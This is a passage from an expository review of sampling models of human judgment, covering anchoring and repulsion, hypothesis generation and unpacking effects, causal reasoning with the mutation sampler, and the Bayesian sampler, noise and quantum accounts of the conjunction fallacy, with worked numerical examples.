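Anchoring is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after correction for publication bias. But the effects vary greatly between studies. They were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people saw it only incidentally, or when it measured a different kind of quantity from the one being estimated.

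This pattern fits the theory that people treat anchors as hints, as they might treat the slider in the earlier waiting-time example. When someone asks whether a river is longer than 2,000 kilometres, the listener can reasonably infer that the answer isn't obvious and that 2,000 is not absurd. In many recent experiments, the anchor is presented as another participant's answer, which is a more explicit hint. The theory also explains why time limits make little difference, because a good hint remains useful after longer thought.

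The hint theory explains the wheel of fortune result less well, because a random number should be a poor hint. One response is that participants assume the experimenter wouldn't have asked about the number if the answer were obvious. This is possible but strained, since they had just watched the wheel choose the number. If anchoring on openly random numbers is real, even as a weaker effect, it remains the best evidence that people adjust from something like a starting point.

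Another explanation is selective accessibility, which *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* describes as the dominant theory based on activated knowledge. According to this theory, people consider whether the anchor could be the right answer, and this brings to mind facts that agree with it. Someone who has just asked themselves whether a river is 2,000 kilometres long will think of long rivers. They then base their estimate on a biased set of memories, and further adjustment from the anchor plays no part. (Examples named in a question can steer memory in a similar way.)

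Selective accessibility could occur alongside a Markov chain, since people have to recall relevant facts as well as search for a plausible number. But the direct evidence for selective accessibility has weakened. Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified, partly because other researchers failed to replicate one of its key results. *Perceptual anchoring effects* reports that anchors also influence estimates of proportions that people can see. It is not obvious how selective recall could cause this bias, because people don't need to remember any examples.

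The scale distortion theory holds that the anchor changes what numbers mean to people but not their impression of the quantity. After thinking about a small number, a person may feel that 500 is a lot, and so choose a lower number to express the same impression. If so, the last number a person considers before answering should strongly affect the answer. Researchers tested this in 2021 and found that the last number had little effect, although anchoring itself was robust.

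Several of these theories predict more anchoring when people are uncertain, so finding this effect does little to distinguish them. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchors had more effect on estimates of larger quantities, which people perceive less precisely. An ideal reasoner would also give a hint more weight when their own knowledge is vague.

### When nearby values repel

A chain that starts at the anchor and stops after a fixed number of steps should produce estimates that are too close to the anchor. In many perception experiments, people make the opposite error, which psychologists call repulsion. After comparing a stimulus with a reference value, they give estimates that are too far from that value. *Reference induces biases in late visual processing* cites a classic experiment in which people judged the direction of moving dots relative to a boundary, and then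 reproduced the direction with a bias away from the boundary.

The procedure is almost identical to that of an anchoring experiment, but for decades researchers mostly studied the two effects separately. Spicer, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual and Cognitive Judgments Show Both Anchoring and Repulsion*, looked for both effects in two experiments with 200 adults. They found both in perceptual and cognitive tasks, with estimates shifting toward distant comparison values and away from nearby ones.

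A sampling model can explain this if people use a different rule for when to stop sampling. In a version described by Castillo and colleagues, the chain still starts at the comparison value, but the person keeps sampling until the samples on one side of that value outnumber those on the other by a set margin. The person decides "higher" or "lower" according to which side has more samples, then reports the last sample as the estimate.

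Suppose someone has to say whether a picture contains more than 25 dots, and believes the number is around 26. The first samples fall on both sides of 25, so they don't clearly favor either answer. The chain stops only after it has spent some time on one side, and by then the last sample is likely to be further from 25 than the person's belief would suggest. If the question is about 60 dots instead, almost every sample falls below 60. The person quickly has enough evidence to say "lower" and stops at perhaps 50, long before the chain gets near 26.

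The same mechanism therefore produces repulsion in the first case and anchoring in the second. This is an advantage over a fixed number of steps, and Spicer and colleagues say that none of the leading theories of either effect explains both. But the model was fitted to a known pattern, and repulsion may have other explanations. For example, people may avoid estimates close to the boundary to be consistent with the decision they have just made.

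Repulsion may also explain a puzzle in the studies of time pressure. Röseler and colleagues asked 290 people to mark distances between cities on a line that also showed the anchor. The estimates moved away from the anchor and, on average, overshot the correct value, with people adjusting 129 percent of the distance from the anchor to that value. Spicer and colleagues also used a visual scale, and Röseler and colleagues know of no reports of repulsion when people typed their answers. The way people respond may therefore matter as well as the distance of the anchor.

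Bruckner, Nassar and colleagues (2025) used another stopping rule to explain why children and older adults show more anchoring than young adults. In their task, people moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by a hidden helicopter that occasionally changed position. As Castillo and colleagues describe the model, people take a batch of Metropolis samples and compare its average with their current belief. If adopting the new average would hardly change how well they predict the data, they stop and keep their current belief. Otherwise, they adopt the new average and take another batch.

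People who take small batches stop early more often, so they repeat their last answer or stay close to an irrelevant cue. In the model, age differences in both biases arise because people with fewer cognitive resources take smaller batches. However, the model also estimates how often each person believes the helicopter moves, and a person who thinks it rarely moves will also leave the bucket in place.

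## Generating hypotheses when there are too many to list

In the anchoring experiments, people estimated numbers, so a chain could search by moving up and down a scale. Other questions cover more possibilities than anyone could list. For example, someone who can see only the table in a photograph might be asked to judge the chance that the rest of the scene contains an object whose name begins with C. If the scene hides six different objects from 100 possible kinds, there are about 1.2 billion combinations. The ideal answer is the total probability of the combinations that include a chair, a curtain or anything else beginning with C.

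Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, in *Where do hypotheses come from?* (2017), point out that people often come close to the Bayesian ideal when they are given the possible explanations, but make systematic errors when they have to come up with their own. They propose that people generate hypotheses with a Markov chain, and that the wording of the question determines where the chain starts.

### Likely and unlikely examples

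The model uses the Metropolis algorithm, with hypotheses in place of numbers. The judged probability of an event is the share of steps that the chain spends on hypotheses in which the event happens, so hypotheses that the chain never visits add nothing to this probability. The chain starts from an example in the question if there is one, and otherwise from a hypothesis drawn from the prior.

Suppose the photograph hides one object, which is a chair with probability 60 percent, a canoe with probability 4 percent, or a lamp, plate, rug or vase with probability 9 percent each. The correct probability that its name begins with C is 64 percent. At each step, the person considers one of the other five objects at random and uses the Metropolis rule to decide whether to switch to it.

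Someone who starts at the chair tends to stay there. They accept a move to the lamp only 15 percent (9/60) of the time, so the next sample begins with C 88 percent of the time. Someone who starts at the canoe leaves at once, because every alternative is more probable. Four of the five moves lead to an object that doesn't begin with C, and from there the person has only a one-in-five chance at each step of thinking of the chair. The table gives the average answers in percent, counting the starting object as the first sample.

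| Question | 5 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something beginning with C | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| A chair, or anything else beginning with C | 83 | 69 | 66 |
| A canoe, or anything else beginning with C | 52 | 60 | 62 |

(The first row is exactly right because the starting object is drawn with the correct probabilities.)

All three questions are about the same event. Psychologists call the rise in the second row subadditivity, because people judge an event to be less likely than the same event with some of its parts spelled out. The fall in the third row is superadditivity. Both effects shrink as the chain runs longer. Superadditivity also occurs only with more than one sample, because a person who stopped after the first would answer 100 percent even after reading about the canoe.

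### Testing the effect of examples

*Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) describes four online experiments that tested these predictions. In the first, 59 people imagined a friend who could see a scene and told them one object in it. Participants then had 20 seconds to rate the chance that the scene also contained an object beginning with a given letter. When the friend named a table, some participants rated the chance of "any object beginning with C", while others saw the same question with likely examples (chair, computer, curtain) or unlikely ones (cannon, cow, canoe). Each person answered nine questions, three of each type.

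The model's prior came from a database of scenes with objects labelled by people, so the researchers could not choose it to suit the answers. They fitted only the number of samples and the number of hidden objects. The third experiment repeated the first with a five-second limit and extra pay for speed, and in the fourth, people held three digits in mind while they answered. The table gives each effect in standard deviations of the within-person differences, calculated from the t statistics in the thesis.

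| Experiment | People recruited | Likely examples | Unlikely examples | Fitted samples | Fitted hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 59 | +0.59 | −0.65 | 230 | 6 |
| 5 seconds | 62 | +0.63 | −0.63 | 170 | 3 |
| Three digits to remember | 69 | +0.50 | −0.88 | 110 | 2 |

Subadditivity and superadditivity appeared in each experiment, but the predictions about time pressure and memory load were only partly confirmed. If time pressure and memory load cut the search for hypotheses short, each should increase both effects. Overall, the effects under the five-second limit were about as large as in the first experiment. The faster half of the responses showed more subadditivity than the slower half, but no more superadditivity. Memory load increased superadditivity but not subadditivity. Dasgupta writes at one point that time pressure strengthened superadditivity, which these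 tests don't support, and elsewhere accepts that the roles of time and load need more work.

The fitted number of samples fell under pressure, as expected, but so did the fitted number of hidden objects. The model's account of the changes therefore depends partly on the assumption that people imagined emptier scenes. The sample counts are also hard to reconcile with the evidence that people often use only one or two samples. Many of the 230 samples repeat the same hypothesis, so the number of different hypotheses is much smaller. Still, 170 steps in at most five seconds is at least 34 a second, whereas Vul and colleagues guessed that considering one hypothesis takes a few hundred milliseconds.

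In the second experiment, 180 people saw the same examples after different cues. A crosswalk is likely near a road and unlikely near a sink, and the reverse is true of a coffee maker. Examples that didn't suit the cue lowered people's ratings for both sets of cues, but examples that suited it didn't reliably raise them. Superadditivity therefore appeared in all four experiments and subadditivity in three. The second experiment also showed that an example's effect on a judgment depends on what else the person knows about the scene.

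### Evidence and rivals that backfire

The same mechanism can make supporting evidence lower a judgment. Suppose a patient has a fever, nausea and fatigue, and a doctor has to judge the chance of a gastrointestinal disease. Learning that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer should raise that chance slightly. In a simulation that Dasgupta describes, this family history raises the prior for stomach cancer from 5 to 6 percent, but it also makes the chain start at stomach cancer. Stomach cancer explains the symptoms badly, so the chain soon moves away and draws more of its samples from other kinds of disease, which lowers the judged chance of a gastrointestinal one. Fernbach and colleagues had found this "weak evidence effect" in people, and attributed it to people dwelling on the cause they have just read about and neglecting better ones.

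Naming weak alternatives can backfire in a similar way. If the question is how likely a respiratory disease is "as opposed to" stomach cancer or some other gastrointestinal disease, the chain starts from a poor alternative and leaves it quickly, so the respiratory disease looks more likely. Windschitl and Chambers observed this effect in people and found that it weakened when participants had more time.

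People also give lower probabilities to explanations they thought of themselves than other people give to the same explanations after reading them. In the model, someone who searches for the two most likely diseases also visits other diseases, which lowers the probability they give to the two. Someone who reads the answer starts at a likely disease and tends to stay there. Koehler found no such difference when the question listed every alternative. This fits the model because, with few hypotheses, the chain soon visits all of them wherever it starts. The result is harder to explain with importance sampling, where naming a hypothesis only adds one more sample in its favour.

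### Support theory and availability

The best-known alternative account of unpacking is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Spelling out part of a hypothesis A can increase its support or leave it unchanged, since it may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, could explain this. Both ideas explain subadditivity without assuming a Markov chain.

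Superadditivity is the clearest evidence against this form of support theory, which does not allow "a canoe, or anything else beginning with C" to have less support than "something beginning with C". Models in which people simply retrieve examples from memory and add the named ones cannot explain superadditivity either.

The availability explanation is more flexible. Sloman and colleagues, who reported superadditivity before the 2017 paper, suggested that an unlikely example draws attention away from likelier ones. This is close to what the chain does, and the experiments with scenes don't rule it out. The finding that subadditivity shrinks when people have more time doesn't rule it out either, because more time would also let more examples come to mind. The chain's advantage is that it specifies how far a judgment should move and derives both effects from one rule.

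The model also can't explain why some hypotheses come to mind more easily than others, because in the scene experiments it considers every hypothesis equally often before deciding whether to accept it. Dasgupta acknowledges that it therefore doesn't reproduce the classic availability effects, such as people overestimating how many words end in -ing, and suggests that people learn from experience which hypotheses to consider first.

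Sloman and colleagues found subadditivity for only one item, which raises a further doubt about the effect. In that item, naming a staple gun made people think more broadly about "guns" sold in a hardware store. When the item was excluded, likely examples did not produce subadditivity. Dasgupta suggests that subadditivity showed up in the newer experiments because their deadlines shortened the search. But the first experiment allowed 20 seconds, which is a long time to rate one question.

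### Reasoning about causes from typical cases

Causal reasoning raises the same problem, because a system of n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible states. Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020), propose that people think through a few of these states one at a time. They call their model the mutation sampler, because each step considers changing just one variable.

Suppose low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. Someone who knows that rates are low can learn nothing more about the deficit from the level of savings. This follows from the Markov condition, under which only a variable's effects carry further information about it once its direct causes are known. People regularly violate this condition. They think a small deficit is more likely if savings are high, even when they know the interest rate.

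In the mutation sampler, the chain starts from a state that obviously fits the causal story, with either all three things present or none. Suppose rates are low half the time, and each effect has a 75 percent chance when rates are low and a 25 percent chance otherwise. If half the chains start from each of the two states, the expected numbers of visits imply these chances of a small deficit when rates are low.

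| | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | Exact inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings are high | 87% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| Savings are normal | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Some chains start in the state where all three are present, so it gets extra visits. High savings and a small deficit occur together in that state, which makes them seem related even after the interest rate is known.

The extra visits also explain a second error. If either alcohol or flu could have caused a friend's headache, learning that the friend drank last night should make flu less likely. People lower their estimate for flu too little, and sometimes not at all. In the model, the state with both causes and the headache is again a starting point, so the model visits it too often and its estimate for flu is too high.

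Davis and Rehder fitted the model to 19 datasets from 690 people who had judged probabilities in causal systems. It outperformed exact inference on all 19, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. For judgments about whether objects belonged to a category, it did better on 21 of 25 datasets. Much of the model's success comes from its typical starting states, since removing them harmed the fit to the probability judgments more than letting the chain jump between any two states did.

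They also asked 120 students to distribute 50 pennies among the eight states of a three-variable system to show how often each state should occur. When two causes shared an effect, the mutation sampler fit the students' distributions better than exact inference did. When one cause had two effects, exact inference fit better after the penalty, although the distributions still violated the Markov condition.

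These errors persist when experimenters vary which variables play which role, or call them only A and B, which suggests that they don't depend on beliefs about particular variables. Such beliefs could lead to the same answers. For example, someone who suspects that a hidden factor can block both effects of low interest rates has good reason to treat savings as a clue to the deficit.

The best evidence for the starting states comes from predictions about new cases. If low interest rates caused small deficits but prevented high savings, the typical states would be those in which the two effects differ. The model then predicts Markov violations in the opposite direction. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) describes an earlier study that found them. Rehder then tested a system in which one cause promotes an effect by one route and prevents it by another. No state fits all the links,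 so the sampling chain has no obvious place to start and the violations should vanish. Among 112 students, the average violation was 9.6 points when every link was positive and 2.5 points, not reliably different from zero, when one was negative.

The model's prediction about time has failed. Davis and Rehder expected time pressure to reduce the number of samples and so increase the errors. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) gave people 6, 9 or 20 seconds per question in two experiments. In the first, the average error was 14.5 percentage points with the shortest limit and 12.6 with the longest, so the deadlines affected accuracy. But they changed neither the Markov violations nor the failure to discount a second cause. For systems with a chain of causes or one common cause, the data were over 100 times as likely in the first experiment,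 and 48 times as likely in the second, if deadlines had no effect on Markov violations as if they had one. The researchers excluded many people for inaccurate answers, leaving 26 of 41 in the first experiment and 17 of 37 in the second.

In the first experiment, answers moved towards 50 percent under the shortest deadline. The mutation sampler can produce exactly 50 percent when the chain never reaches the relevant states, but shorter deadlines did not make that answer more common. *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* (Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen, 2023) extends the model by combining the samples with prior expectations about the answer. Kolvoort and colleagues note that a prior favouring answers near 50 percent could explain the general shift towards that value.

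Such a prior would not explain why the Markov violations stayed the same. Perhaps people can finish their samples well within six seconds, since the chains fitted to Rehder's students averaged only about 17 steps. In that case, something other than the deadline stops the search, and the model doesn't yet account for it.

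## Turning a few samples into a probability judgment

In the simplest sampling models, people report an event's probability as the share of their samples in which it happens. This works well with hundreds of samples but badly with two. Suppose someone imagines throwing a ball at a coconut twice and hits it both times. The share is 100 percent, but two hits don't justify certainty. If the real chance of a hit is 70 percent, both imagined throws will hit or both will miss 58 percent of the time, so the thrower would usually judge a hit to be either certain or impossible.

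Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for this. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a person counts the successes in a small sample and combines the count with a general expectation about probabilities. The correction can make individual judgments more accurate, but it pulls them towards 50 percent. With one further assumption, it produces the conjunction fallacy, the error people make in the Linda problem.

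### The Bayesian sampler

The person treats the probability of the event, θ, as an unknown quantity. Before drawing any samples, they give each possible value of θ a weight proportional to

θᵝ⁻¹ × (1 − θ)ᵝ⁻¹

This is a symmetric beta distribution. If β is 1, all probabilities are equally plausible. If β is below 1, probabilities near 0 and 1 are more plausible than those in the middle. When S of the N samples are successes, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by θˢ × (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ˢ. The mean of the resulting distribution is

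estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

In effect, the person adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count. With β at 1, two successes in two samples give an estimate of 3/4 instead of 1. Setting β to 0 gives the raw share and amounts to assuming in advance that every event is either certain or impossible.

Let P be the person's underlying probability, the one they would reach with unlimited samples. On average S equals N × P, so

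average estimate = (N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

The table shows the formula's results when β is 1 for someone who thinks 10 percent of days are icy and 9 percent are both icy and frosty.

| Event | Underlying probability | Samples | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not icy | 90% | 5 | 78.6% |
| Icy | 10% | 5 | 21.4% |
| Icy and frosty | 9% | 5 | 20.7% |
| Icy and frosty | 9% | 3 | 25.4% |

Estimates of high probabilities are too low, and estimates of low ones are too high. Psychologists call this conservatism, a word they also use for revising beliefs too little after new evidence. Zhu and colleagues argue that "bias" is a misleading name for it, because someone who has seen an event fail to happen five times should not conclude that it never will.

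Whether the correction improves accuracy depends on which probabilities people usually have to judge. If all probabilities are equally common, five samples give a mean squared error of 0.024 with a β of 1 and 0.033 with the raw share. But the raw share is more accurate for events with a probability below about 13 percent or above 87 percent. Zhu and colleagues estimated how common different probabilities are from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" appear in British English, and from the numbers people attach to them. The best-fitting β was 0.27, which means people mostly talk about events that are very likely or very unlikely. If people have to judge probabilities with that distribution, a β of 1 would be less accurate than the raw share, and a β of 0.27 would reduce the raw share's squared error by only about 10 percent.

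### How the conjunction fallacy arises

In the last two rows of the table, the average estimate for "icy and frosty" is below the 21.4 percent for "icy" when both come from five samples, but above it when the conjunction gets only three. The Bayesian sampler's average judgment is therefore fallacious only if it draws fewer samples for conjunctions than for single events. With fewer samples, the imaginary successes and failures have more weight, so the estimate moves closer to 50 percent.

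Individual judgments also vary by chance. With five samples for each question, a person would rate "icy and frosty" above "icy" 24 percent of the time, below it 28 percent of the time, and equal to it the rest of the time. With three samples for the conjunction, the fallacy occurs 67 percent of the time. Reducing β from 1 to 0.27 leaves this rate unchanged but shrinks the average gap between the two ratings from 4 percentage points to 1.4.

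Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples when judging a conjunction than when judging a single event, because they have to check two facts about each sample and so may get through fewer in the same time. Estimates of conjunctions also vary more than estimates of single events, as they should if people draw fewer samples. But the model treats the two sample sizes as free parameters and does not derive them from the time or effort that checking takes.

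The person must also draw new samples for each question. If they used the same imagined days for both questions, they could never count more days that were icy and frosty than days that were icy. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, object that throwing away the first set of samples seems wasteful. The objection is strongest when people see both options together, as in the Linda problem, because they could easily reuse their samples. Yet people commit the fallacy considerably more often when choosing between options than when estimating each probability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a summary of their samples, and that being asked for a precise number prompts them to draw more. Both suggestions are plausible, but they add to the model, and the paper's experiments do not test them.

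The model correctly predicts that the conjunction fallacy can be rare. If a conjunction is much less likely than either of its parts, the extra pull towards 50 percent is too weak to reverse their order. Experiments have found such cases, where people commit the fallacy less often than they would by chance. This counts against the idea that people judge a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its parts, because an average can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

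### Sums that should cancel

Judgments are incoherent when they break the rules connecting probabilities, and the conjunction fallacy is only one example. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts devised a broader test. They asked people separately about events, conjunctions and disjunctions ("A or B"), then added and subtracted the answers in combinations that must equal zero under probability theory.

For example, every icy day is either frosty or not frosty, so P(icy and frosty) + P(icy and not frosty) − P(icy) should be zero. With five samples per question and β at 1, the three average estimates are 20.7, 15.0 and 21.4 percent, which leaves 14.3 percentage points. Each estimate has the form

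(1 − 2d) × P + d, where d = β / (N + 2β)

The terms containing P cancel. Each added judgment contributes one d and each subtracted judgment removes one, so the result is d multiplied by the difference when the number of subtracted judgments is taken from the number of added ones.

| Combination that should equal zero | Added | Subtracted | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
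| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | 2 | 1 | d |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 3 | 1 | 2d |

(The last column assumes equal sample sizes. With fewer samples for conjunctions and disjunctions, even the first combination can differ slightly from zero.)

People's judgments follow this pattern closely. Combinations with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms average about zero, those with one extra added term have a reliably positive average, and those with two extra have an average about twice as large. The explanation that people judge Linda by her resemblance to a stereotype doesn't predict this regularity in judgments about the weather.

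But the pattern shows only that something pulls judgments towards the middle. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that someone who answered 50 percent to every question would produce deviations of the same kind. People don't do this, since their answers vary with the question, but we can't identify the cause of the pull from the sums alone.

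### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts explain the pull by faulty memory. In their model, probability theory plus noise, a person recalls instances and reports the raw share, but misreads each instance with probability d. An icy day may be counted as not icy, or the reverse. The average estimate is then

(1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

This is the same formula as before, so five samples with β at 1 have the same average effect as misreading one instance in seven. The noise model explains the conjunction fallacy by assuming that people misread conjunctions more often. The sampling model can produce the same effect with fewer samples, since three samples correspond to misreading one instance in five. The two models therefore predict identical averages for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, although the pull is a mistake in the noise model and a sensible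 correction in the sampling model.

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. Suppose 10 percent of days are frosty, 10 percent are icy and 9 percent are both, so the correct answer is 90 percent. In the noise model, the person counts the days they read as frosty and finds the share they also read as icy. Ordinary days are so common that most of the days read as frosty are misread ordinary days, so the average answer is only about 40 percent. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only frosty days and applies the usual correction, which gives 79 percent.

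The difference affects another set of combinations, including

P(icy | frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) × P(not frosty) − P(icy)

The noise model predicts an average of zero because the misread instances cancel out. The Bayesian sampler predicts about 7 percentage points here and a negative value for pairs of events that are closely related and common.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with 59 students, who answered 40 questions three times each. The rare pair was icy and frosty weather, and the common pair was "normal" and "typical" weather. Seven of the eight such averages, four for each pair, differed reliably from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. When they fitted the models to each student's average answers, the Bayesian sampler did best for 40 students, the noise model for 18 and the raw share for one.

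In a second experiment, 84 students judged the probability of cold and rainy weather, and of windy and cloudy weather. These events are less closely related, so the models make similar predictions, and the averages were close to zero. The Bayesian sampler still fitted 52 of the students best. The results were less clear when the researchers fitted the models to every answer instead of each student's averages. The Bayesian sampler fitted better when they allowed at most 17 samples per question, but when they allowed more, the models tied in the first experiment and the noise model fitted better in the second.

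The conditional judgments are evidence against the noise model's account of how people select instances, but not against its claim that people sometimes misread them. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the model's defenders could assume that people imagine only frosty days and sometimes misread whether those days are icy. The two models would then predict the same average judgment for every question.

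### What repeated answers reveal

The models still differ in how much a person's answers should vary when they hear the same question again. If an event never occurs in the person's five samples and β is 1, the Bayesian sampler gives one-seventh, about 14 percent, every time. The noise model's answers also average about 14 percent, but each answer is 0 percent if the person misreads none of the samples and at least 20 percent otherwise. The table compares the models on other events and gives the spread as a standard deviation in percentage points.

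| Underlying probability | Average answer in both models | Spread, Bayesian sampler | Spread, noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 0 | 16 |
| 10% | 21% | 10 | 18 |
| 50% | 50% | 16 | 22 |

In both models, answers vary most near 50 percent. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, derive the exact relation between the variance of a person's answers and their mean, m. In the noise model it is

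variance = m(1 − m) / N

while in the Bayesian sampler it is

variance = m(1 − m) / N − d(1 − d) / N

Both models predict that the variance, plotted against m(1 − m), forms a straight line with a slope of 1/N. The line meets the vertical axis at zero in the noise model and below zero in the Bayesian sampler. Researchers can run this test without knowing anyone's underlying probabilities. They applied it to the two earlier experiments and two new ones. In all four, people answered each question three times.

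| Experiment | People | Intercept | Estimated samples | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, first earlier experiment | 59 | −0.026 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| Weather, second earlier experiment | 84 | −0.007 | 6.7 | 0.35 |
| Weather, new | 69 | −0.024 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| Future events, such as an early UK election | 111 | −0.006 | 6.4 | 0.29 |

All four intercepts were reliably negative. This is the best evidence that people adjust their estimates after sampling, because most other sources of error, such as typing errors and misunderstandings, would add variance and push the intercept up. Many theories of judgment describe a fixed calculation with random error added at the end. These theories predict roughly the same variance at every probability, which doesn't match the data.

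The estimates of β are also close to the 0.27 from everyday language, although Sundh and colleagues made them without the language data. The estimated number of samples is between three and seven, far fewer than the steps in the chains fitted to the photograph experiments. However, the Bayesian sampler assumes that its samples are independent.

The test cannot exclude misreading, because misread instances move a person's answers along the same line without changing its intercept. People could both misread instances and correct for small samples. Only 76 of the 323 individual intercepts were statistically significant, which the researchers expected with three answers per question. A model in which people represent probabilities on a logarithmic scale can also produce a negative intercept with some settings. Rounding is also a concern, because someone who always rounds a small probability to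 5 percent will show no variance at that value, even if they never adjust for sample size.

### Confirmation and quantum probability

Some psychologists think people may take "bank teller" in the Linda question to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make the feminist bank teller a reasonable choice. Huang and colleagues review experiments that excluded this reading, for example by listing "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option. Fewer people committed the fallacy in these experiments, but it rarely disappeared.

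Large conjunction effects are harder for the sampling models to explain. With β at 1, five samples for the part and three for the conjunction, the average estimate for the conjunction can exceed that for the part by at most 6 percentage points, and the gap is that large only when both are close to impossible. This is too small to explain the almost threefold difference between the estimates for seven-letter words. Zhu and colleagues attribute that difference to recall. Part of the conjunction fallacy may therefore depend on which examples come to mind rather than on how people convert them into a number.

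Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori challenged the noise model in 2016. Their evidence, adapted here to Linda, is that people sometimes judge that if Linda is a bank teller, she is more likely to own an umbrella than to be a feminist, yet they also judge "bank teller and feminist" more likely than "bank teller and umbrella owner". Crupi and Tentori propose that people respond to confirmation, meaning how much the description of Linda raises the probability of the added detail. The description supports her being a feminist but has no bearing on whether she owns an umbrella.

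The Bayesian sampler cannot produce this reversal on average. It moves all conditional judgments towards 50 percent by one rule and all conjunctions by another, so the order within each group stays the same. Costello and Watts replied that their own model can match the reversal with suitable settings, because it treats conditional judgments differently. They also found that the fallacy was less frequent when confirmation was stronger, which is the opposite of what the confirmation theory predicts and weakens confirmation as a general explanation.

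A more ambitious rival replaces the rules of probability themselves. Quantum models of judgment borrow the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that the brain works by quantum physics. They represent a person's state of belief as an arrow and each answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the arrow for Linda is 30 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", and those two directions are 50 degrees apart. Judged directly, "bank teller" has a probability of

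cos²(80°) = 0.03

A person judging the conjunction considers "feminist" first, which turns the arrow to that direction, and then "bank teller":

cos²(30°) × cos²(50°) = 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.31

The conjunction therefore gets a much higher probability than "bank teller" alone. Because question order matters in quantum models, they also explain why answers change when an interviewer reverses the order of two questions, which the Bayesian sampler with independent samples does not.

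This simple version still requires a conjunction to be judged less likely than its more likely part, and people often break that rule too. Huang and colleagues therefore developed the quantum sequential sampler, which adds noise and a gradual sampling process to the quantum rules. They tested it on 1,451 Americans, who each made 78 judgments shortly before the 2020 presidential election about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that the quantum sampler consistently outperformed the Bayesian sampler in predicting these data.

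Huang and colleagues write that the noise model can't explain conjunctions that people rate above both parts. This is true only if people misread conjunctions as often as single events. If they misread conjunctions more often, "icy" and "frosty" in the weather example would each average 21 percent and "icy and frosty" 25 percent. Their objection about likely events is harder to answer. When a conjunction and its parts all have probabilities above 50 percent, a stronger pull towards the middle lowers the conjunction, so neither sampling model produces the fallacy on average, but experiments have found it in such cases. Both models also imply, implausibly, that people are unsure whether there is a flying cat made of cheese outside the house. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people answer such questions by other kinds of reasoning.

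The election estimates also violated complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. Among 553 of the participants, Imannezhad and colleagues found that estimates for Trump and Biden winning the same state missed this total by an average of 25 percentage points. Random sampling could account for much of that average, because totals above and below 100 percent both count as misses. For a state that a person considers evenly balanced, three samples with β at 0.27 would give an average miss of about 26 points.

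The result for pairs of states is more damaging, because a pull towards 50 percent, however strong, can't explain it. Two candidates and two states give four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities should total 100 percent. People's totals were off by an average of 125 points, whereas someone who answered 50 percent every time would total 200 percent and be off by only 100 points. People must have systematically overestimated the combinations, which Huang and colleagues describe as a new and unexpected finding.

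A prior centred above 50 percent could raise all four estimates, but other evidence points the opposite way. *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* (Tee, Sundh and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged the probabilities of dice rolls. Their answers were pulled towards values below 50 percent, and also varied most in that range. An asymmetric prior in the Bayesian sampler could capture this, but the biasing mechanisms of the noise model and the quantum sampler could not. However, the Bayesian sampler explains much less if a modeller can choose one prior for dice and another for elections after seeing the answers.

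The quantum sampler fits the election data better, but it explains the error differently. With more samples, judgments in the Bayesian sampler approach a coherent set of beliefs, while those in the quantum sampler approach quantum probabilities, which can themselves contain the conjunction fallacy. In a later comparison, Huang and Busemeyer found that people who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, committed fewer fallacies. The quantum sampler captured this trend best, although they also identified limits to it. An experiment that increased the number of samples people drew would be a more direct test.

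These comparisons used the simple Bayesian sampler. A later version, *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, draws samples that depend on one another and also models confidence and response times. It reproduces the effects of mentioning likely or unlikely examples in a question, which the simple version cannot do.

### Coherence and accuracy

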